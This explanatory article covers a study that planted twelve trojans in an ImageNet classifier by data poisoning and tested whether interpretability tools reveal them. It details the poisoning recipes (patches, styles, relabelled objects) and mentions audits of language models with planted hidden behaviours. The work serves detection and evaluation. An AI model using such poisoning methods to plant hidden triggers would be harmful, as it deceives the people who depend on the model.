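# Human tests of whether interpretability tools reveal planted trojans in image classifiers

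## The question, the tools and the 2023 study

Interpretability tools help people work out why a neural network produces the outputs it does. For networks that recognise images, most of these tools produce pictures, such as a heat map laid over a photograph or an artificial image to which some part of the network responds strongly. It is hard to know whether these pictures, though easy to make, represent the network accurately. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) hid twelve faults in an image classifier, each with a cause they had chosen, and measured how well twenty-five tools revealed those causes.

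### Image classifiers, trojans and triggers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. The main one in the study is a ResNet-50, a widely used network design. It sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a public collection of about a million labelled photographs. The classes are narrow, with separate ones for bullfrogs, ladles and piggy banks.

The picture enters the network as a grid of pixel values and passes through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer using weights set in training, then passes on a result called its activation. The last layer has one neuron for each class, so a ResNet-50 for ImageNet outputs 1,000 scores. The softmax function turns these scores into confidences by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes the confidences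 positive and add up to 1. The network's answer is the class with the highest confidence.

Neurons in earlier layers have no such labels. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier gets most of the training photographs right, and nobody decides what an inner neuron should respond to. A classifier can therefore do well on its test photographs while relying on something its makers never intended. Testing reveals this only if the test photographs include some that the classifier gets wrong as a result.

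A trojan, which security researchers often call a "backdoor", is a behaviour that someone plants in a network so that a specific feature of the input causes a chosen wrong output. The feature that sets the trojan off is the trigger, and the wrong label is the target class. In one of the study's trojans, the trigger is a small picture of a smiley emoji and the target class is "bullfrog". The network will almost always label a photograph of a wallet or a wolf a bullfrog if the smiley is pasted somewhere on it. Without the smiley, the network treats the photograph much as it did before the tampering. Casper and colleagues planted this trojan by data poisoning, which meant pasting the smiley into a small share of the training images, changing those images' labels to "bullfrog", and training the network further on the altered collection. The other eleven trojans have different triggers, including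 forks and the visual style of a jaguar's coat.

Trojans first drew attention as a security threat, because an attacker who can tamper with training data can secretly plant a trigger that changes a model's output. The most worrying triggers for security are those that no person would notice. Casper and colleagues instead chose triggers that members of the public could easily recognise, because they wanted to test whether a tool could help a person find them.

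### Why interpretability tools are hard to grade

Suppose a tool draws a heat map over a photograph of a harvester in a field, and the map highlights the hay. The network may have relied on the hay, or it may have relied on something else and the map is wrong. There is no known answer to check the map against, because the network's output depends on millions of weights that nobody can interpret directly, which is why people wanted the tool.

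Researchers have tried several ways round this. The simplest is to look at the output and judge whether it makes sense. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that much of the field's evaluation relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They did not dismiss this entirely, because people are the right judges of whether something is intelligible to people. But a heat map can look sensible because it marks what a person would have used to recognise the object, even if the network used something else.

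A more objective check is to blot out the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how far the network's accuracy falls. But Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) explain in *What Do You See?* that pictures with blotted-out regions look unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Retraining the network on blotted-out pictures removes this problem but takes a great deal of computing time.

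With a planted trojan, researchers know in advance what a correct explanation should show. The harvester example comes from Lin and colleagues, who had trained a network to label any picture with a yellow square in it as a "tench", a kind of fish, and had stamped such a square in the corner of the photograph. The heat map still highlighted the hay. They knew the map was wrong because they had added the square, but someone unaware of it might well have accepted the hay as the explanation. Lin and colleagues ran the same test on 36 trojaned networks with seven methods for making heat maps, scored the results by computer, and found only one method that could uncover the whole trigger. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) later extended this kind of test to invisible triggers that differ from one picture to the next.

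Lin and colleagues used a trigger as an answer key before the 2023 study, which does not cite them. Casper and colleagues extended this approach to tools that have no example of the trigger, and asked people to interpret what those tools produced.

Even with an answer key, researchers must decide what a tool should have to do to pass. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. If researchers claim that a tool helps people find errors, they should show people finding errors with it. The strongest evidence comes from real users doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Experiments in which lay people do a simplified version of the task provide the next strongest evidence, and they cost less and allow more participants. A computed measure needs no participants and costs even less, but somebody has to establish that it tracks what people can do. As Casper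 and colleagues present it, Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) adds that a tool should be competitive at a useful task, which requires comparing it with the user's other options. Finding a trojan is a reasonable candidate for such a task because it has a right answer and resembles the everyday engineering problem of tracking down a fault that the test photographs do not reveal.

The weakness of these tests is that a planted fault may differ from one that arises by accident. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output, so finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging. They treat success on their test as one piece of evidence about a tool, and a follow-up report, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), describes tests of this kind as only "a basic sanity check".

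Researchers who study language models, the networks that generate text, have raised the same doubt about this method. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls planted behaviours a prominent way to measure how useful interpretability tools are, but adds that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, showed that how hard a behaviour is to uncover depends substantially on how the researchers trained it in. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found large differences in this difficulty even between models that displayed the planted behaviour equally strongly. The images in the 2023 survey came from a single network, trojaned by data poisoning, so planting the trojans in a different way might have changed how the tools compared.

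### Attribution and synthesis

The twenty-five tools belong to two families, and the difference between them is what a user must already have in hand.

An attribution method takes a network, an image and one of the network's outputs, and scores each pixel by its contribution to that output. The result is called an attribution map or saliency map, and the hay-coloured heat map above is an example. If the network classifies an image containing a smiley as a bullfrog, a good attribution map should be bright on the smiley and dark elsewhere. No attribution method can show a smiley that isn't in the image.

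Feature synthesis does not require an image containing the trigger. The user picks a behaviour, such as a high score on the bullfrog output, and an algorithm constructs a new input that produces it, typically by adjusting an artificial image step by step to raise the score. If a smiley easily raises the bullfrog score, something like a smiley should ideally appear in the image. The result is often distorted, and a person has to work out what it depicts.

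This matters most for faults that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. The question is whether an explanation tool could warn her.

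To find out, they trained some networks to depend on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others without that dependence. They then compared the explanations for the two kinds of network on ordinary images without any of these signals. If the explanations look alike, the engineer has nothing to alert her to the dependence. None of the methods they tried could conclusively reveal it. These included several attribution methods, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user names, and one that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

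Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study in which 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One of two groups was warned that the classifier might be relying on irrelevant signals. No explanation method helped the unwarned group detect the problem. In the warned group, only the concept-based method showed evidence of helping, and only for visible signals. These results are good independent support for half of the contrast. Adebayo and colleagues did not test synthesis, so we don't know from their study whether it would have helped the engineer more.

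Casper and colleagues also argue that someone who has images containing the trigger can run the network on them and look at the mistakes. If the network labels every photograph stamped with a smiley as "bullfrog", the trigger is obvious without a heat map. They cite Krishnan for the view that inspecting data directly may match or beat an interpretability tool, and a 2021 study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution maps helped people less than example images did. They allow that attribution can be useful for studying how a network handles an individual image, but they object to using it to search for faults that the available data do not contain.

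The synthesis methods also had an advantage in the 2023 test, because Casper and colleagues knew the target class of every trojan and aimed the methods at it. An engineer with no suspicions would not know to examine the "bullfrog" class, and might have to generate and inspect images for all 1,000 classes.

### The study and its two tests

*Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* first appeared as a preprint in February 2023. Its seven authors, from MIT, Tsinghua University and Peking University, later renamed it, changed some of the measurements and published it at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. The preprint scored attribution maps by their distance from the trigger's true position and used a blank map as the baseline. The conference version uses correlation instead, and its baseline is an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines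 in a picture without using the network. Accurate descriptions of the study can therefore differ on the attribution results, depending on which version they describe.

People judged only the images from the nine synthesis methods. In surveys with 1,000 participants altogether, they looked at those images and chose the trigger from eight options. A computer scored the maps from the sixteen attribution methods by comparing them, pixel by pixel, with the known position of the trigger.

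The study's abstract is confusing on this point because it describes the whole project as a test of whether tools "can help humans discover" trojans, then lists the attribution methods among those tools. In places the paper also calls the sixteen attribution methods "feature visualization techniques", although feature visualization, which optimizes an image to activate one neuron strongly, is a form of synthesis. *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper's MIT thesis of February 2024, distinguishes more clearly between a permissive condition, with access to data that contain the trigger, and a stringent one, without that access.

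The scoring differs because an attribution map covers the same grid of pixels as the image, so a program can check whether the bright part falls on the smiley. A synthesized image has no correct position to check, so it is judged by whether someone can recognise a smiley in it. As a result, the study has no common scale for the two families. When Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less", they are comparing a correlation with a rate of correct answers, and nobody in the study tried to identify a trigger using both an attribution map and a synthesized image.

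Most attribution methods were no better, or only modestly better, than the edge detector at locating the trigger, even though every test image contained it. Synthesis methods that used an image generator were among the most useful to the survey participants, but no single method led participants to the right trigger even half the time on average.

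## Planting triggers that a person could name

Casper and colleagues planted all twelve trojans in one ResNet-50 by training it further on poisoned data. They made two complete passes through a training set of about 1.28 million photographs.

The researchers drew each trojan's target class at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the pairings look arbitrary. A strawberry makes the network classify an image as "goose", and an apple makes it classify one as "bucket". Drawing at random keeps researchers from picking pairs that happen to suit a particular tool, and nobody can guess the trigger from the target class. They chose the triggers deliberately, to be visually varied and easy to recognise.

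In an interview with Filan (2023), host of the research podcast AXRP, Casper said the focus on recognisable triggers was largely for convenience. He thought invisible triggers were worth studying too, but researchers would then need an automated way to decide whether a tool had recovered one, because human judges could not. The choice also made the tests somewhat less realistic, since a pasted cartoon or a drastically repainted photograph doesn't look like the natural features that tend to cause problems, or like what an attacker would want to plant.

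### Patches

A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted into a photograph. The patch is 64 by 64 pixels and covers about 8% of the 224-by-224 photograph. Casper and colleagues poisoned one photograph in 3,000 this way, or roughly 430 in the training set.

The easiest way to do this would be to paste an identical square into the same corner every time, but the network could then link "bullfrog" to anything the 430 photographs had in common, including the corner or the square's sharp outline. If the network had learned to respond to sharp outlines, an accurate tool would produce an image full of them, and the test would count it as a failure because the listed answer is a smiley.

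Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of each patch to stop the network from associating sharp edges with the trigger. They also shifted the patch's colours at random, added a little random noise to every pixel and pasted the patch at a random position. The poisoned photographs then had little in common except the design of the smiley.

Varying the trigger should also make the trojan less brittle. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, showed that attacks using a trigger with a fixed appearance and position can fail when the trigger in a test image differs from the one used in training. Synthesis methods at best approximate the trigger, so a network that responded only to one exact square in one corner would give them little signal for reconstructing it.

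### Styles

A style trojan responds to the texture of the whole picture. To make one, Casper and colleagues used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures of another. Leon Gatys and colleagues published the technique in 2016. It uses a network that already recognises visual features, and adjusts an image until its features match those of the original photograph and the correlations between its features match those of the style source. With jelly beans as the style source, a piggy bank keeps its outline but looks as if it is made of jelly beans.

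The researchers again poisoned one photograph in 3,000. This trigger is not pasted at a particular position and can affect every pixel. Casper told Filan that the style sometimes wiped out most of what was recognisable in the photograph and sometimes barely changed it. The researchers tuned the process to work acceptably on average.

Filan had looked for examples of the poisoned pictures to see how much they resembled jelly beans, but hadn't found any. Casper said he was withholding the poisoning code because a planned competition would use secret trojans, and its details could help entrants guess them. He offered to send the code to anyone who agreed not to compete.

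### Natural features

For the third type, Casper and colleagues changed the labels of training photographs but not the pixels. For example, they used a pretrained detector to find photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled them "cicada". They adjusted the detector's confidence threshold for recognising an object until it selected about one photograph in 1,500, or roughly 850, for each trojan. Emily Wenger and colleagues described a similar method in 2022.

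They also made sure none of these triggers was an ImageNet class. If "fork" had been one of the 1,000 labels, the false label for images containing a fork would have competed with a correct one.

Casper told Filan that these trojans closely simulate the practical problem of a network picking up a bias from its training data. An ordinary ImageNet network learns to associate forks with food and tennis balls with dogs because they appear together in photographs. Casper expected the results for natural features to be the most relevant to practical debugging.

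This more realistic trigger was harder to control. The detector made mistakes, so some of the 850 photographs may have contained no fork. Other photographs that did contain a fork may have fallen below the threshold and kept their correct labels, which would have weakened the network's association between forks and "cicada". Natural forks also vary in shape, size and angle far more than copies of a single patch do.

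Casper and colleagues state that the rate for natural features applies to each trojan. If the rates for patches and styles do too, the twelve trojans together put false labels on about 6,800 photographs, or roughly one in 190.

### Triggers that need the right background

Eight of the twelve trojans are universal, so the trigger is meant to work in a photograph of anything. The other four, two patches and two styles, are class-universal, so the trigger is meant to work only in photographs of a particular class. For example, the green star should make the network label a photograph of a wallet "orangutan", but not a photograph of a dog. Casper and colleagues included class-universal trojans because some real failures come from unusual combinations of features that are harmless alone.

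To produce this behaviour, the researchers pasted green stars on photographs of wallets and relabelled them "orangutan". For each of these, they also added the star to a photograph from another class and kept its original label. Without this second set, every photograph with an added star would be labelled "orangutan", and the network could learn to respond to the star alone. With both sets, it can match the labels only by using the star and the wallet together.

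The source classes were also drawn at random. An ImageNet class averages about 1,280 training photographs, so if the usual rate of one in 3,000 of all training photographs had applied to the class-universal trojans as well, about a third of the wallet photographs would have been poisoned. A synthesis method needs more information to find a class-universal trojan than a universal one, because it has to put the trigger in the right kind of photograph.

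### How well the trojans took hold

The success rates below measure how often each trojan works when its trigger is present in a validation photograph, which was not used to train the network.

| Trigger | Type | Scope | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Universal | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Universal | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Class-universal (wallet) | Orangutan | 98.0% |
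| Strawberry | Patch | Class-universal (red wolf) | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Universal | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Universal | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jelly beans | Style | Class-universal (piggy bank) | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Class-universal (ladle) | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Universal | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Universal | Bucket | 38.7% |
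| Sandwich | Natural feature | Universal | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Universal | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The patches and styles average about 94%, and the natural features about 37%, even though the natural features had twice as many poisoned photographs. Casper told Filan that the detector's errors and the variety of natural objects were reasons for the weaker results. The detector probably also selected the validation photographs, so some of the apparent failures may be photographs without the object. Even the fork's 30.8% is a large effect, since a network without the trojan should almost never classify a photograph of a fork as "cicada".

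The fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on clean validation photographs by 2.9 percentage points. That loss is large enough that someone who had the original network for comparison might suspect a problem, but they could not tell from it which feature to look for or which of the 1,000 classes to examine.

Earlier versions of the study reported more favourable numbers. In the February 2023 preprint, Casper and colleagues reported an accuracy loss of under 2 points and said that all but one of the natural-feature trojans worked on at least half of the photographs. They lowered "half" to 40% in a revised preprint. In the conference version, only the donut trojan exceeds 40%. The conference figures are preferable because they are the latest and give a separate rate for every trojan.

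### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

Casper and colleagues concede that planted trojans are unusually strong associations, and so may be easier to find than accidental faults. In support, they cite *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting poisoned examples in training data.

Part of that work supports using trojans as a test. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the network towards "cat". They also showed that an attacker can use a tennis ball to trigger the "tennis ball" label without tampering with the training data. They argue that nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature unless one makes assumptions about the data or the attack. On this view, a planted trojan and an accidental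 fault are the same kind of thing, though how much they differ in strength remains an open question.

Khaddaj and colleagues define strength by how quickly a network learns a feature. Let g(k) be the network's average score for the given label on examples that have the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the improvement from one more training example. A successful trojan must have some strength by this definition. The score is low when no training example contains the trigger and high when all the poisoned examples are present, so it has to rise somewhere in between. But this does not prove that the trigger is stronger than every natural feature in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that it was, and then checked the assumption by experiment.

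They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and poisoned it in eight different ways. For each poisoned version, they trained 100,000 small networks on random portions of the data, usually half, to estimate how strongly the trigger affected each training image. If the assumption held, the poisoned images should have had the highest estimates. They measured how well the estimates separated poisoned images from clean ones with a score that is 100% when every poisoned image ranks above every clean one and about 50% for a random ranking. Seven of the eight set-ups scored 97% or more.

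The eighth scored only 60.9%. It had so many poisoned images that the network could learn the trojan from a random half of the data, and further examples made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, although the trojan worked very well. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, the score rose to 99.3%. Strength in their sense depends on how quickly the network learns a trojan, so a trojan with low measured strength can still work reliably once learned.

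These experiments make the objection plausible, but they don't show whether it holds for the 2023 study. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of their images, while Casper and colleagues poisoned 0.03% to 0.07% per trojan in a much larger and more varied collection. The success rates are more direct evidence. About 430 photographs with a smiley, a third of the number of genuine examples in an average class, were enough to plant a trojan that worked 95.8% of the time. The concern therefore applies more strongly to patches and styles than to natural features.

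Natural features may also be easy to find because the planted link makes them look out of place. Forks normally appear with plates, tables and meals, so a fork looks normal in a synthesized image of a food class. Forks don't normally appear with cicadas, so a person searching for faults would have much more reason to notice a fork in an image meant to bring out "cicada".

A trojan's strength only partly determines how hard its trigger is to identify. The elephant-skin trojan worked on every validation photograph, but no synthesis method reliably helped survey participants identify the style triggers.

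The February preprint did not mention this limitation. In the conference version, Casper and colleagues say that a tool's failure on their test may not be strong evidence against the tool, partly because the trojans may be easy to find. Their other reasons, such as the small number of trojans and the reliance on multiple-choice questions, support that conclusion, but an easy test makes failure more informative and success less so. A tool that cannot reveal a strongly planted trigger is unlikely to do better with a weaker, accidental one.

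## Testing attribution maps against a known trigger

Casper and colleagues graded the sixteen attribution methods on only the four patch trojans. A style trigger can change every pixel, so a map could never highlight the wrong place. A fork used as a trigger has a position in the photograph, but someone would have to trace its outline before a program could check a map against it.

### How attribution methods score pixels

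Ten of the sixteen methods rely on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as one input changes, here the rate at which the "bullfrog" score changes as one pixel gets brighter. Software runs the network forwards to get the score, then works backwards through the layers to get the gradients for all pixels at once. The simplest of these methods, saliency, uses the gradients themselves as the map.

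Gradients measure only the effect of tiny changes, so a gradient map can miss the trigger when the network is already confident. If the smiley is plain to see, making it slightly fainter may hardly change the bullfrog score. The gradients on the smiley are then close to zero, and the map fails to highlight it.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets round this by collecting gradients along the way from an empty picture to the full one. The user picks a baseline picture, often plain black. The software blends the baseline into the photograph in small steps and computes the gradients at each step. For each pixel, it then multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's total change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, give a formula that amounts to this:

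attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the photograph, b is the baseline, F is the score for the chosen class, and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all photograph).

A picture with only two pixels is enough to see the difference. Let s be the brightness of a smiley pixel and t the brightness of a background pixel, and suppose the bullfrog score is

F = 1 − (1 − s)² + 0.1t.

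In the photograph both pixels have brightness 1, so the score is 1.1, and the smiley pixel supplies 1.0 of it. The gradient for s is 2(1 − s), which is 0 when s = 1, while the gradient for t is always 0.1. A saliency map would therefore rank the background above the smiley. With a black baseline, integrated gradients averages each pixel's gradient as brightness rises from 0 to 1, then multiplies the average by the change in brightness. The gradient for s falls evenly from 2 to 0, so its average is 1 and the smiley gets an attribution of 1.0. The background gets 0.1. The two attributions add up to 1.1, the difference in score between the photograph and the black picture, and integrated gradients keeps this property in real networks.

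The choice of baseline can also hide pixels that matter. A pixel with the same value in the photograph and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, the black eyes of a smiley would stay unmarked however much the network relied on them. Some variants reduce this problem by averaging over many baselines, such as pictures from the training set.

The other six methods change the picture and measure how the score changes. Occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus described in 2014, is the most direct. It covers a small square of the photograph with a plain colour, runs the network again and records how far the score drops. It assigns that drop to every pixel under the square, then moves the square and repeats until it has covered the whole picture. If the squares overlap, each pixel gets the average drop for all the squares that covered it.

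Suppose a network gives 0.96 confidence in "bullfrog" for a photograph of a wolf with a smiley in the snow. Covering a square of snow lowers the confidence to 0.95, so the pixels there score 0.01. Covering most of the smiley lowers it to 0.10, so those pixels score 0.86. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so mapping it this way takes 49 extra runs of the network. Smaller squares or overlapping positions give a finer map but take more runs.

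The size of the square affects the map as well as the amount of computation. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features. A square much larger than the feature gives the same score to the feature and everything around it. If the square is much smaller than the feature, enough of the smiley may stay visible for the network to recognise it, so the score barely changes. If a photograph contains two smileys, the network can still recognise one when the other is covered, so the map could be dark on both.

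Several of the remaining methods estimate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the change in the result when it joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. For an image, the contributors are pixels or regions, and the result is the class score.

### Turning a map into a score

Casper and colleagues took all sixteen methods from Captum, an open-source library of explanation tools. They pasted patch triggers into 100 photographs from outside the target class, then ran the methods on the trojaned ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19, an older network design in which they had planted the same patch trojans.

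For each photograph they made a mask, a grid with a 1 at every pixel of the patch and a 0 everywhere else. Each attribution map held values between −1 and 1. They scored the map by its Pearson correlation with the mask:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² ]

The sums run over all pixels, aᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, mᵢ is the mask's value there, and ā and m̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the map matches the mask perfectly apart from brightness and contrast, about 0 if the map is unrelated to the patch, and negative if the map is darker on the patch than elsewhere.

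The mask has only two values, so the formula reduces to something easier to read:

r = (average on the patch − average off the patch) × √[p(1 − p)] / σ

In this version, p is the share of the picture that the patch covers, and σ is the standard deviation of the map's values. For these patches, p is 0.082 and √(p(1 − p)) is 0.274. A map scores well if it is much brighter on the patch than off it, relative to how much its brightness varies overall. Making the whole map brighter or dimmer doesn't change its score.

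A correlation of 0.2, for example, is hard to interpret without a baseline. Casper and colleagues used an edge detector as their baseline, as Adebayo and colleagues had in a 2018 study of saliency maps. The detector doesn't use the network, so an attribution method that locates the trigger no better than the detector does has gained nothing for that task from its access to the network. The blurred borders of the patches made the trigger a little harder for the edge detector to find, but a cartoon smiley or a green star still has strong outlines inside the patch.

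### Occlusion and the rest

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others beat it on average, but by margins that Casper and colleagues call relatively modest. They published the correlations as a chart without printing the values.

| Method | How it scores pixels | Against the edge detector |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Uses the gradient at each pixel | Modestly better on average |
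| Input × gradient | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | No better on average |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients on the way from a baseline and multiplies by the pixel's change | No better on average |
| Gradient SHAP | Averages gradients at random points between the picture and random baselines | No better on average |
| DeepLift | Traces differences in activation between the picture and a baseline back to the pixels | No better on average |
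| DeepLift SHAP | Averages DeepLift over several baselines | No better on average |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Divides the score among the neurons of each layer in turn, back to the pixels | No better on average |
| Deconvolution | Passes only positive signals back through the network | No better on average |
| Guided backpropagation | Does the same, but only through neurons that were active | No better on average |
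| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies guided backpropagation by a coarse map from a late layer | No better on average |
| Occlusion | Covers one square at a time and records the fall in score | Consistently better |
| Feature ablation | Replaces chosen pixels or groups of pixels with a baseline value | Modestly better on average |
| Feature permutation | Swaps pixel values between pictures | Modestly better on average |
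| LIME | Hides random sets of regions and fits a simple formula to the scores | Modestly better on average |
| KernelSHAP | Does the same, with weights chosen to estimate Shapley values | No better on average |
| Shapley value sampling | Adds pixels or regions in random orders and averages the change each one brings | Modestly better on average |

The paper's text gives the number of gradient-based methods as ten but names only nine, bringing the total number of methods named to fifteen. The missing one, DeepLift SHAP, appears in the labels on the results chart.

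Five of the six methods that alter the picture beat the edge detector on average, but only one of the ten gradient methods did. Casper and colleagues do not remark on this difference, and part of it may come from the scoring. Hiding 50,000 pixels one at a time would take 50,000 runs, so people who use picture-altering methods on photographs commonly hide whole blocks. The resulting maps consist of filled patches, which look more like a square mask than the speckled maps that gradients often produce do.

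Negative values may also have hurt the gradient methods. Many attribution maps give negative scores to pixels that count against the chosen class. If half the pixels on a smiley trigger score +1, the other half score −1 and the rest of the picture scores 0, then the average score is the same on and off the trigger. The correlation is therefore 0, even though every nonzero score falls on the trigger. With the minus signs removed, the same map would correlate perfectly. Saliency, the only gradient method that beat the baseline, usually discards the signs, and Adebayo and colleagues define it that way in their 2020 study.

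Two of the weaker methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, have a more basic defect. In that study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of an ImageNet network with random ones, starting from the top layer and working down. An explanation of the network's output should change when the output becomes nonsense. But the maps from these two methods, and from some versions of LRP, stayed much the same while the higher layers were being randomized. In a trojaned network, the link between the smiley and the label "bullfrog" has to run through the last layer, which contains the bullfrog neuron. A method that is nearly insensitive to changes in the top layers is a poor choice for finding such a link.

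Occlusion led in both the revised preprint and the conference version of the 2023 study, but the order of the other methods changed, so their exact ranking deserves less weight. The preprint used the same correlation measure and also described 100 images and the same two networks. In it, Casper and colleagues also reported that only occlusion won consistently, but the runner-up was gradient SHAP, which "fared slightly better" than the edge detector on average. The conference version drops gradient SHAP from the winners and adds the five methods in the table.

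A correct map would also be scored lower in some cases. Two of the patch trojans are class-universal, meaning the trigger is designed to work on images from one source class. A correct map for the green star would therefore highlight the wallet as well as the star, but the mask contains only the star. Casper and colleagues do not say how they divided the 100 photographs among the four trojans, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

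A method can also make the opposite error. If it tends to mark conspicuous things, it would mark a smiley on a wolf even in a network with no trojan. The edge detector partly guards against this by showing how well a method can do by marking conspicuous things alone. A fuller check would run each method on the clean network with the same stamped photographs and see whether it stopped marking the smiley. In their 2022 study of unknown signals, Adebayo and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that attribution methods were prone to false alarms, indicating that a network relied on a signal when it did not.

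### How the measure changes the verdict

The February 2023 preprint measured distance with the mean absolute error, or L1 error, which is the average difference between the map and the mask across all pixels, ignoring sign. Casper and colleagues compared the methods with the edge detector and with a blank map, which is 0 everywhere. Most methods had a lower error than the edge detector, but most had a higher error than the blank map.

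Losing to an empty picture sounds damning. But a blank map is wrong only on the patch, which covers 8.2% of the pixels, so its error is only 0.082. Now take a map with a value of 0.5 all over the patch and 0.05 everywhere else. Nobody could miss the bright square. Its error is

0.082 × 0.5 + 0.918 × 0.05 = 0.087,

which is worse than the blank map. Its correlation with the mask is 1, the best possible score.

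A map that highlights the patch can still have a higher error than a blank map if it also has low values across the background, because the background is so much larger than the patch. For maps with values between 0 and 1, the average value on the patch must be more than 11.25 times the average elsewhere for the error to be lower than a blank map's.

A few more invented maps show how far the two measures diverge. Lower errors and higher correlations are better.

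| Map | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere (blank) | 0.082 | Undefined |
| 0.5 on the patch, 0.05 elsewhere | 0.087 | 1.00 |
| 1 on a single pixel of the patch, 0 elsewhere | Just under 0.082 | 0.015 |
| 1 on a tenth of the patch's pixels, 0 elsewhere | 0.073 | 0.30 |
| 1 on half of the patch, 0 elsewhere | 0.041 | 0.69 |
| 1 on the patch and on an equal area elsewhere, 0 on the rest | 0.082 | 0.67 |

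Correlation is undefined for a blank map because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the map's values, which is 0 when they do not vary. Once Casper and colleagues switched to correlation, they could no longer use a blank map for comparison.

Mean absolute error also explains why the edge detector looked so weak in February and so strong later. An edge map with a value of 1 on 30% of the patch's pixels and 20% of the pixels elsewhere would have an error of 0.241. An attribution map with the same pattern at a tenth of the brightness would have an error of only 0.098, although it has the same correlation, 0.07, and contains no more information about the trigger. A method can therefore beat the edge detector on mean absolute error just by producing a dim map. Methods that give extreme values to a few pixels are likely to produce dim maps, because scaling those values down to fit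 the range makes everything else faint.

Correlation is the better of the two measures because it ignores a map's overall brightness, which a viewer can adjust. But it can give similar scores to maps that would tell an engineer quite different things. A map that marks half the trigger and nothing else scores 0.69, and one that marks the whole trigger plus another object of the same size scores 0.67. The first map would point her to one cause, the smiley, while the second would leave her with two possible causes and no way to choose between them.

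Casper and colleagues warn that some of their example pictures are misleading because they rescaled the maps and then cut off values above 1, which hides differences among the brightest pixels. They do not specify whether they also cut off values in the maps they scored. Doing so could change the correlations, although rescaling alone would not.

The choice of measure also affects results for problems other than trojans. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds so well that it could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy. The researchers then used a standard index of visual similarity to check whether attribution maps highlighted the background.

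Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with two answer keys. The first gave full weight to the whole background and none to the animal. The second weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the background alone, with no animal in front of it. Of the fifteen methods, two variants of the gradient map scored lowest against the first key, with similarities of 0.063 and 0.075, and highest against the second, with 0.89 and 0.98. The second key is partly made from a method's own output, so scores against it reflect consistency as well as accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from these scores that attribution methods could identify the false background signal. This conclusion is more favorable than the result of the trojan test, and both depend on how the researchers defined the answer key.

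### Whether people can use the maps

In the first preprint, Casper and colleagues defended the methods that had scored worse than a blank map. They argued that a map can suggest to a person that the trigger matters without highlighting exactly the trigger. They repeated the caution on their website, writing that weak scores do not necessarily make the methods useless.

A person could recognize a trigger from an attribution map with a low correlation score. A map that marks only a tenth of the patch's pixels has a correlation of 0.30, but if those pixels trace two eyes and a mouth, anybody would see the smiley. Finding out whether this happens in practice requires experiments with people, and the 2023 study did not show its attribution maps to anyone in its surveys.

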